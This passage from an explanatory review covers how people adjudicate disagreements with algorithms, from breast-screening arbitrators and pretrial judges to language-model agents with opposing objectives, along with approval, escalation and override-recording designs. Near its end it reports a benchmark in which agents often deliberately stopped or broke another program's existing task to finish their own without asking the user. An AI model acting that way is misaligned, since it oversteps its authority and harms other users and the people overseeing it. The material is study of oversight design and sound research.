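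The table gives the number of women with cancer whom at least one reader wanted to recall, and the number still recalled after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| When the cancer was originally found | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Before the next screening | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
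| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The AI arm led by 70 cancers before arbitration. After arbitration it led by only nine, which is small enough to be chance. Most of the initial lead came from cancers that doctors had originally found only later. Arbitrators cleared most of those women, so using the AI did not result in earlier detection overall.

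A simulation would have missed the arbitrators' effect on cancer detection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a companion study of the same AI, simulated replacing the second reader and found a 17.7% increase in cancer detection. With real arbitrators the increase was 2.6%, although the two studies did not cover the same group of women.

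The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a woman with cancer for recall. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Always following the AI would have meant recalling both groups, with about 25 unnecessary recalls for each woman with cancer, compared with four in the AI arm as a whole.

It would not have recovered all of them either. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so a recall could have led doctors to examine healthy tissue and send the woman home. Even a recall for a real abnormality can miss the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* found that a Swiss programme had already recalled and investigated 13.5% of the women who later had interval cancers, but had not found the disease.

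Some of the dismissals reflect ordinary disagreement among specialists. In the human arm, which used no AI, the new arbitrators cleared 26 of the 352 women whose cancers the screening programme had originally found. A different pair of arbitrators might have recalled some of the 93.

The arbitrators also had reasons to doubt the AI. They could compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, which the AI did not analyse, and a spot that has not changed in three years looks less dangerous. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. The AI also made an average of 1.27 false markings per case in these 93 women, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer, and gave no score to show which marking was most suspicious. Warren and colleagues suggest adding such scores, having the AI use earlier images, and reducing false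 markings.

Replacing the second reader with AI also gave the arbitrators more work. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and by 22% at the other. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time still fell by 36% and 44% respectively.

### One flag counts for more than another

Dembrower and colleagues suspected that consensus radiologists were "nudged towards a negative decision" on the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. A later analysis of the trial, summarised in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, divides the cases by who flagged them. The last column is the product of the other two.

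| Flagged by | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer | Cancers per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

In each of the first two rows, only one of the three readers flagged the case. The consensus radiologists were three times as likely to recall the woman when that reader was a colleague as when it was the AI, yet the AI's flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses.

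The recalls imply very different trade-offs between the two kinds of error. When both radiologists but not the AI had flagged a case, the meeting recalled 39 healthy women for every woman with cancer. When only the AI had flagged it, the meeting recalled between three and four. A single weighted sum would apply the same trade-off to both groups. But these ratios are averages, and the next most suspicious case in the AI group would probably have been less likely to be cancer than those already recalled. The meeting may have been too strict with the AI, too lenient with colleagues, or both. The investigators planned to count interval cancers among the dismissed cases, which would help settle this.

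### Too much trust and too little

The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the first section, found the opposite problem, with radiologists often accepting wrong suggestions from the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% correct to 24.8% when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Each radiologist judged the suggestion alone, whereas an arbitrator usually also knows that a human colleague has disagreed with the AI.

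A later study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), examined why trainee radiologists changed their ratings after seeing AI output. Some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Confidence gained this way could make an error harder to correct, because a reader may defend it more firmly without having looked at the image again.

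In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the source of the first reading matters. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of the same 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned whether the first reading came from an AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether the reviewer was told which. All markings looked alike so that their style would not reveal the source.

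For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI, mainly because reviewers rejected more of its false alarms. But the AI raised so many false alarms that final accuracy was still lower after its readings (80.8%) than after human readings (85.0%). Across all first readers, reviewers accepted 201 of 394 false alarms and missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had also missed, with each breast counted separately.

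These reviewers had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may partly explain why they behaved differently from the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who began with ten correct suggestions. The high proportion of cancers may also have made the reviewers more alert than in routine screening.

### What blinding would cost

Sossavi's results give little support for hiding the source of a finding from adjudicators, which is one remedy if adjudicators treat the same finding differently depending on its source. Reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they did not. According to the paper's abstract, the increase came from learning that the first reader was an AI, but the reported statistics fit a comparison of all 880 readings, including those with a human first reader.

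Reviewers also dismissed 13 correct cancer flags, all from the AI. They knew the source of the flag in seven cases and did not in the other six. The numbers are small, but the near-even split suggests that something other than the AI label led reviewers to reject these flags. Many of the tumours were small or faint, and false markings elsewhere in the image may have distracted the reviewers.

Hiding the source would also discard useful information. In the Stockholm trial, a case flagged by the AI and one radiologist was about seven times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as one flagged by both radiologists but not the AI. If adjudicators had known only that two of the three readers flagged a case, they would have had to treat both kinds of case alike.

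There are also practical obstacles to blinding. Warren and colleagues could not hide which opinion came from the AI, because it drew its markings on the images while the human reader's opinion was on paper. Software could put both in the same format, as Sossavi's team did. But in Germany the original readers attend the consensus meetings, and in Denmark the arbitrator may have been one of the original readers. Blinding there would require other radiologists, and there are already too few.

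As a compromise, adjudicators could record their own verdict first and then be shown who flagged the case and where. The programme could then count how often this information changed their minds. Warren's arbitrators looked at the current and earlier images before seeing either opinion, but they gave only one verdict, at the end. If recording an extra verdict took each member of a pair one minute, the 2,158 arbitrations in the AI arm of the first London centre would require about 72 more hours of specialists' time, for some 23,000 women screened.

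## Pretrial release: judges overruling combined risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a first hearing whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. Release protects the liberty of someone not yet convicted, but that person may miss a court date or commit a crime. Many courts therefore give the judge a risk score, and judges often overrule it.

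It is hard to tell whether judges are right to overrule the scores, because when a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. In breast screening, by contrast, follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that a third reader dismissed.

### Three scores from one record

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system, not AI in the modern sense. Its nine factors cover the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that supports the tool, explains that the factors produce three results: two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Some factors affect more than one result. For example, a charge that was already pending at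 the time of the arrest counts against the person in all three.

Consider an invented defendant who had a charge pending when police made the new arrest, has one earlier conviction and missed one hearing last year. The points for missing court come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

| Factor | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | Yes | 1 |
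| Earlier conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | One | 2 |
| Missed hearings before that | None | 0 |
| Total | | 4 |

Three or four points convert to a score of 4. Suppose the score for a new arrest is also 4 and there is no violence flag.

The tool's *PSA Requirements* (2022) direct courts to report the three results separately and never merge them into one score. This is sensible because the risks call for different responses. For example, a text reminder the day before a hearing may help a forgetful defendant appear, but it is unlikely to prevent a burglary.

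### The table that turns scores into advice

Before using the PSA, a court system must adopt a table, usually called a release conditions matrix, that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. In the *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the invented defendant's scores of 4 and 4 lead to level 4 of 5, and a violence flag would add another level. In the *Sample Release Matrix* from Calaveras County, California, the same scores lead to level 1 of 3, the least restrictive.

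Part of the difference could be factual, because the same score can correspond to different arrest rates in different places. About 68% of people with a new-arrest score of 4 are likely to stay free of arrest in Calaveras County, compared with 78% in Missouri, according to the *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix*. But the table also contains a value judgement about liberty and safety, because local rates cannot determine how much risk to accept. Calaveras County puts our defendant on the lightest level despite a 32% chance of a new arrest, and moves to level 2 at the next score, where the chance is 45%. Another county with the same percentages could limit the lightest level to people with at most a 20% chance.

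Local officials make that judgement. The Calaveras table carries the names of the county's superior court and probation department. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a subcommittee of the Criminal Justice Council took on reviewing the local table, according to the council's notice on the end of the PSA trial (2019). Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises that a table should never recommend detention. Dane County's table did recommend cash bail, which keeps anyone who cannot pay in jail.

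### The Dane County trial

The first randomised trial of such a tool in real hearings also took place in Dane County. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every case, but the judge received a printout of the results only if the case number was even. The printout gave the scores, the table's recommendation and the criminal history behind them.

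The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal history. Of this information, only the criminal history enters the PSA.

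The Associated Press (2019) reported on a hearing from this period in which the defendant had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one for allegedly throwing his fiancée to the floor and punching her. For the missed-court score, three pending cases count the same as one. The court commissioner called the case "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured a signature bond.

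The published analyses cover 1,891 first arrests. The counts below come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30%) | 232 (24%) |
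| Signature bond where the table recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail where the table recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) hardly changed how often judges set cash bail, but it slightly changed who had to pay it. Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it. Even so, they overrode almost half of the recommendations for cash bail, but only about one in nine of those for a signature bond.

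Imai and colleagues found hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

### Judging decisions whose outcome is missing

A judge can make two kinds of error. One is to give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again. The other is to set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

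cost = share of cases with the first error + ℓ × share of cases with the second error

The weight ℓ represents how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. But court records can't show whether cash bail was unnecessary, because once a judge has set it, no one can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Because the case number determined who saw the PSA, the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which can be observed, or unnecessary cash bail, which cannot be identified directly. Any difference between the groups in the first share must therefore be offset by an equal and opposite difference in the second.

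The counts for new arrests in Imai's analysis show how this works:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

The first error became 1.1 points less common. The second row implies that unnecessary cash bail became 0.7 points less common, although nobody can say how common it was. With ℓ = 1, the total improvement is about 1.7 points after rounding. A simple margin of error is about seven points either way, so the PSA could have helped noticeably, done nothing or done harm. Ben-Michael's team used more refined statistics on slightly updated data and also found no significant improvement.

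The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so the researchers could not compare judges with the score directly. Among the cases decided without the PSA, the judge departed from the recommendation in 284. In 195 of these the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome is on record. The outcome is unknown only for the other 89, in which the judge set cash bail against the recommendation. The researchers calculate the best and worst results possible given these 89 cases, and use the other half of the trial to narrow the range.

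### Judge, score and both together

Even with that uncertainty, the recommendations alone would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. The two did not differ significantly in the share of all cases that had a release followed by an arrest. On new arrests, the judges were clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the data do not show which was better. The longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers the other two risks, with thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. The judges therefore did better on violence even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as a release followed by a violent arrest. The recommendations were not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

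The trial does not show that judges predict behaviour better than the nine factors do, because it tested the scores together with Dane County's value judgement and cannot separate the two. The recommendations called for cash bail in 36% of cases and the judges set it in about 25%, so the recommendations were bound to produce more unnecessary bail unless they were much more accurate. A more lenient table would have reduced that error without changing any scores.

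Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the best way to combine judge and PSA was to show the recommendation only when both scores are fairly high and the violence flag is present, which would prevent about one error in 100 cases. They gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judges. Llama 3 was not given the police account or the lawyers' arguments, and it is far behind the models of 2026, so its result is weak evidence of what AI could do now.

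All these figures come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) have since delivered a final report to the county. The earlier analysis also assumes that what a judge saw in one case did not affect the judge's decision in the next. Judges who read hundreds of PSA printouts might learn to apply the same criteria in cases without one, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it is.

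### Overrides in Kentucky

Kentucky made a pretrial risk tool mandatory in 2011, partly to reduce its jail population. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the mandate, but more than half of that gain was gone by early 2016. Stevenson attributed this to judges "going back to their prior ways."

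These figures show that a mandatory score may change decisions only briefly, but they do not show that the judges were wrong. A judge may return to old habits because the tool was unhelpful or because the habits were comfortable.

Alex Albright, an economist, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. In some Kentucky cases judges received a recommendation along with the prediction, and in others they received only the prediction. In borderline cases with the same prediction, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common. The findings fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who can share the blame if someone released on the tool's advice commits a crime.

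Judges also differed in how closely they followed the advice. Albright shows that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail. According to a summary in the child-welfare research described below, an earlier version of the study found that this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. This is good evidence that overrides can be unequal, but weaker evidence about accuracy, since people with the same score can differ in ways that a judge sees but the score doesn't capture.

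### Most judges do worse, and a few do better

The most direct measurement of overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), first issued by the NBER, an economic research institute, and since published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The paper uses bail decisions from one American city, with data starting in October 2016 according to an NBER summary.

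The study also lacked outcomes for defendants who were detained. Ben-Michael and colleagues group it with studies that use courts where chance largely determines which judge hears a case. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants and a lenient one releases 80% of a similar group. The behaviour of the additional 20% gives some idea of what the people detained by the strict judge would have done. The method depends on the two groups being alike.

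When judges in this city overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so they had knowledge or skill that it lacked.

This finding and the Wisconsin trial's result can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies answer different questions. The trial compared all the judges' decisions with the output of a strict local table. Angelova's team examined each judge's overrides in another court. Judges as a group can demand bail unnecessarily less often than a strict table would, even if most of them choose poorly which defendants to treat as exceptions.

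*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), a second study by the same economists, suggests one reason for poor overrides. Judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Judges learn nothing about a defendant from an approaching election, so something other than evidence must have caused at least some of the overrides at other times, or the lack of them before a vote.

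### Hotline staff and a faulty score

The best case for overrides comes from outside the courts. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county started giving them a score, from 1 to 20, that uses public records to estimate the risk to the children in each report. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home reached 18, the software labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

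A fault then made some of the scores wrong, often because the software read parts of a family's history as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

The workers investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, but they shifted their attention to calls with high scores. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault, so they overrode 43% of the false labels, even though each override needed a supervisor.

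Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second, which suggests that the workers had chosen well. For scores that were too high, a clear difference appeared only at the top of the scale.

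The workers had information that the faulty score lacked, because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's real history in the county's records. They had also learned to read those records before the score existed. De-Arteaga's team wonders whether staff who have only worked with the score would do as well.

The study therefore shows that people can catch a score computed from wrong data if they can see the right data. Because it used the corrected score as its standard, it does not show whether they would improve on a score that works. The evidence on services has the same gap as the bail data, since no investigator visited the families whose calls the workers closed. Most of the errors were also small, so workers rarely faced a severe test.

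### Private information or inconsistency

Overrides may bring in information that the score lacks. A judge in Dane County knows what the police officer saw and may know that the defendant has a job and a family nearby, and the PSA includes none of this. The hotline workers and the best 10% of judges show that people can use such knowledge well. But overrides may instead mostly add inconsistency or bias, which fits the results for most judges in Angelova's study, the effect of elections and the racial gap in Kentucky.

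The type of task may explain much of the difference. A worker who sees that the score has missed a family's earlier cases is correcting a fact and can check it immediately, while a judge who feels that a defendant will come back to court is making a forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people are less reliable at forecasting, and that no one can confirm a forecast on the day it is made.

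A third possibility is that judges disagree with the table, not with the score. Dane County's judges rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. A judge who accepted every score but used a more lenient table would produce the same pattern. These overrides would be consistent, even though they would contain no private information. They would give the county a reason to discuss its table, and training judges to trust the score would not resolve them.

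A court could start to tell these cases apart by asking judges to state whether they overrode the advice because of an error in the record, a relevant fact outside it, or a different view of acceptable risk. Others could check the first two reasons without waiting for the outcome.

Finding the few judges whose overrides deserve special trust would be much harder. A judge whose overrides are right 60% of the time needs about 100 overrides with known outcomes before the record is clearly better than a coin toss, and only overrides towards release produce those outcomes. If a judge mostly overrides the score to detain people, no one could check the results of those detentions case by case, even over a whole career.

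## Language-model agents given opposing objectives

In most of the earlier cases, a single program produced all the scores. A newer design gives each objective its own language-model agent, a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools. One agent might assess an alert from a security perspective and another from an operations perspective. If their recommendations differ, a rule, another model or a person settles the disagreement.

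This design keeps the objectives separate, so people can see which action each one favours. It also suits organisations that buy software from several suppliers, because an agent can represent a supplier's program without revealing how the program works.

A method that only chooses between the two agents' recommendations can miss the best option. For the server in the first section, the best option was to restrict its traffic, which neither agent would recommend.

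### Negotiation on a simulated power grid

Negotiating agents can reach an option that neither proposed at first. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, using a simulated local power grid with diesel generators, solar panels and batteries. Two Claude 4.5 Sonnet agents, one focused on cost and the other on resilience, had to agree on settings for one evening hour. The cost agent's best plan was to run the generators and discharge the batteries, while the resilience agent's was to save the diesel and charge the batteries for an emergency.

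The researchers compared three procedures. In the first, the agents exchanged offers directly. In the second, a third agent acted as mediator and suggested compromises. In the third, a fixed formula calculated the compromise c in each round k from the agents' proposals x:

cₖ = Σ wᵢ,ₖ · xᵢ,ₖ / Σ wᵢ,ₖ

All the weights w start at 1. After that, an agent's weight grows as it moves closer to the last compromise:

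wᵢ,ₖ = distance(xᵢ,₀, cₖ₋₁) / distance(xᵢ,ₖ, cₖ₋₁)

Suppose the cost agent first proposes drawing 600 kilowatts from diesel and 300 from the batteries, while the resilience agent proposes using no diesel and charging the batteries at 300. The first compromise is 300 from diesel and nothing from the batteries. The cost agent then concedes on diesel and proposes 300 from each source, while the resilience agent concedes on the batteries and proposes nothing from either. Both weights rise to 1.41, and the new compromise is 150 from each source.

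The compromise moved because the agents conceded on different devices. If both had moved straight towards the first compromise, it would have stayed the same, however far each moved. The formula therefore rewards agents for conceding what matters least to them.

The table gives the average result of 20 trials for each procedure, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome for that agent's objective and 0 the worst.

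| Procedure | Cost | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three procedures beat the midpoint on both objectives. Direct negotiation reached Pareto-optimal settings, but its results varied a lot and often favoured one side. More structure made the results steadier and fairer but moved them away from the Pareto-optimal options. The unfairness of direct negotiation does not show in the averages, probably because trials that favoured opposite sides cancelled out.

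In one trial that Poudel and colleagues describe, the agents reached agreement in five rounds by negotiating directly and in nine with the mediator. With the fixed formula, they had not agreed after ten rounds because the resilience agent blocked the batteries from discharging, so the software imposed its last calculated compromise. A real grid company might prefer to escalate this to a person, but the experiment had no human adjudicator.

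The cost agent's instructions also included a warning that it would "not be considered in the future" if there was no agreement within ten rounds. That pressure is harmless in a dispute over a few kilowatts, but it might lead a security agent to concede a limit that should have been a hard constraint.

### Arbitration by confidence

Another approach compares how confident the two sides are. Wu (2025), in *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture*, applies it to faults in rotating machinery. A simple statistical classifier makes a diagnosis from vibration measurements. A language model that can read images then examines the same measurements along with charts of the vibration. The system adjusts both confidence figures to match actual accuracy more closely, and applies these rules:

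1. If the diagnoses agree, accept them if the higher confidence is at least θ.
2. If they differ, accept the language model's diagnosis if its confidence is at least θ and exceeds the classifier's by at least Δ.
3. Otherwise abstain, which sends the case for manual review or more data collection.

In one case, the classifier diagnosed a gear fault with 46.6% confidence, while the language model correctly diagnosed looseness with 85% confidence. With hypothetical settings of 70% for θ and 20 percentage points for Δ, the language model's diagnosis would easily be accepted. If instead the classifier were 95% confident and the language model 60%, the system would abstain, because it never accepts the classifier's diagnosis when the two disagree, however confident the classifier is.

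Accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 67.1% for the classifier alone. Wu does not report how often the system abstained, so we can't tell how much of the work people would have to do. The language model receives the classifier's diagnosis and confidence before giving its own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings would be.

Both diagnosers are trying to identify the same fault, so they disagree about facts. A confidence margin is much less useful when agents have different objectives. A security agent could be 95% confident that an intruder controls a server while an operations agent is 99% confident that isolating it would cost 80,000. Both could be right, and the four-point difference would not justify preferring the operations agent's advice.

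### Rules declared in advance

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes settling conflicts between objectives before the agents start work. SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, the four things that a designer must specify. The constraints may be hard, soft (an agent may break them at a stated cost) or escalation constraints, which pass an action to a person. When several agents work together, their constraints combine as follows:

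- Any agent's hard constraint blocks an action. If this leaves no way forward, the system escalates the case.
- If soft constraints overlap, only the highest cost counts.
- An agent working for another agent can do only what both have authority to do, and it inherits the other's constraints. An agent therefore cannot escape a limit by handing the task to a less restricted one.
- If a conflict arises that no declared rule covers, the system escalates it.

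Suppose the security agent has a hard constraint against leaving a compromised server connected, and the operations agent has one against disconnecting the payment server. If an intruder takes over the payment server, the constraints rule out both leaving it connected and disconnecting it, so a person must decide.

Taking the highest soft cost avoids counting the same harm twice, for example when two agents each assign a cost of 100 to the same privacy violation. Applying this method to separate harms would be a mistake. An option with a breach cost of 15,000 and a disruption cost of 14,000 would beat one with a breach cost of 16,000 and no disruption, even though the first option's total cost is almost twice as high.

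Besanson rejects letting agents negotiate conflicts in ordinary language because "the resolution is then unauditable". An auditor can check whether software applied a written rule, but has no such standard for judging a bargain between two models. This is a good objection to open-ended negotiation, but a weaker one to the grid experiment, which used a fixed formula. An auditor could recalculate every compromise in that experiment, even without knowing for certain why each agent conceded. The grid researchers also used the logs to work out why the resilience agent had stopped conceding.

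There is a separate argument for hard constraints over large penalties. Let an action bring a gain G with probability 1 − ε and a penalty M with probability ε. An agent that maximises expected reward will take the action whenever

ε < G / (G + M)

With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 1,000,000, the agent accepts any risk of the penalty below about one in 1,000. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it. But a rule against all risk would forbid almost everything, so a practical hard constraint has to depend on something the software can observe, such as the size of a payment.

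*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a philosophical case for setting rules and escalation conditions in advance. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would defeat the agent's purpose, while reviewing overall patterns later would be too coarse to protect her commitments to colleagues and students. She should therefore set rules beforehand and revise them after inspecting what the agent did. This lets her make judgements when she has time to think, but the first unforeseen conflict may cause harm before she revises the rules.

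Besanson tested SARC on 50 simulated runs of 1,000 purchase orders each. Without checks before execution, about 27 orders per run broke the hard rule that purchases above €50,000 need approval. SARC stopped all of them, as did two simpler systems. When Besanson made the check miss 10% of violations and enforcement fail 5% of the time, 3.7 violations per run got through. The test used one purchasing agent, so it doesn't show how well the rules for combining several agents' constraints work.

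Software meant to find compromises, such as restricting a server's traffic, also needs responses between approval and refusal. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six: pause an action, escalate it, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, or roll it back. Tallam found that the core decision software takes a few millionths of a second per decision, but has not yet tested the whole design with working agents.

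### Waiting for approval

All these designs need someone to answer when a case is escalated. In Besanson's example, an order of at least €50,000 waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the software refuses it if nobody replies. The average wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. If cases arrive at random at rate λ, and each of c reviewers can handle μ cases an hour on average, a standard model of queues gives

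average wait = P(all reviewers are busy) / (cμ − λ)

The purchasing simulation assumes two reviewers who take six minutes per case on average and are busy 42% of the time. The formula gives an average wait of about 1.3 minutes. If the number of escalations doubled, the reviewers would be busy 84% of the time and the average wait would be about 14 minutes. The software would then refuse many orders before anyone had looked at them.

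When nobody answers in time, refusal is usually a safe default for a purchase but less clearly safe for a server, because refusing to isolate it may leave an intruder inside and refusing to reconnect it may prolong an outage. The designer has to choose a default for each action, and that choice favours either security or continuity.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent was working. None relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. But a single programming task can produce dozens of approval requests, and users may start approving them without reading them. The survey shows that companies think human approval is necessary, but it doesn't show that users judge the requests well.

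Tests of approval systems also often leave open whether operators make the right decisions. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes control software for robots that lets a person approve an action beforehand, interrupt it or take over. Over 1,000 simulated trials, the software intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, it reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. These figures measure the software's checks, not the operators' judgement. A simulation can even generate the approvals at random and still test whether the software allows approved actions and blocks refused ones.

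### Recording the person's decision

When a person does decide, others may later need to know why. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that passes between people and agents. The format records an abstention separately from silence, a timeout or a software failure. If a reviewer did not answer, the system can ask again or find someone else who is free, but if the reviewer replied that the decision belongs to a manager, the system needs a different adjudicator.

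CHAP stores an override as a list of the exact changes to the agent's work, together with the original, the final version, the reviewer's name, the reason, the relevant policy and the time. It also records whether the reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Many refinements suggest that the agent's decisions are sound but badly expressed, while many replacements suggest poor judgement.

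The sample record concerns a reply to a customer whose order arrived damaged. The reviewer made the wording warmer and added a sentence about requesting a goodwill credit, explaining that the tone was "too procedural for an eight-year customer". The record lists the edits as a refinement, although another reviewer might consider the credit a new decision. Organisations would need to agree on how to use this field before comparing agents by it.

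Such records could help distinguish overrides based on private information from those based on a different view of acceptable risk, which were hard to tell apart in the pretrial cases. But a reason is useful only if it is honest and informative, and the Norwegian hospital systems accepted any word or character as a reason. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP cannot protect against a person who approves something without reading it, and that reviewers' changes may be wrong.

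CHAP is still a draft. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same tests, which shows that separate systems can exchange the records. The tests do not measure whether the records lead to better decisions.

### What agents do without a declared rule

An agent can escalate a conflict only if it stops when it meets one. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop, using 268 cases in which an existing task occupies something the agent needs. In one case, the agent must train a model on a graphics processor that another program is using to serve users. In another, it must book a room for eight people, but a regular team meeting occupies the only suitable one.

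The researchers first checked that each conflict was real. The new task had to succeed when the resource was free, run into problems when the existing task was using it, and succeed again after the existing task released it. The agent could stop the existing task but had no information about whether it was allowed to. The right response was to try to do both tasks and, if that was impossible, explain the problem and let the user decide.

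The experiment covered 17 models in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Agents recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They deliberately interfered with the existing task in 68.5% of those runs and in 36.1% of the others. This difference makes sense because an agent usually has to identify an obstacle before it can remove it. Better detection of conflicts would therefore not be enough to prevent interference.

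Agents completed the new task and broke the existing one in 44.5% of runs. Across combinations of model and harness, the rate ranged from 25.2% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 61.2% (Qwen3.8-Max), both in Claude Code.

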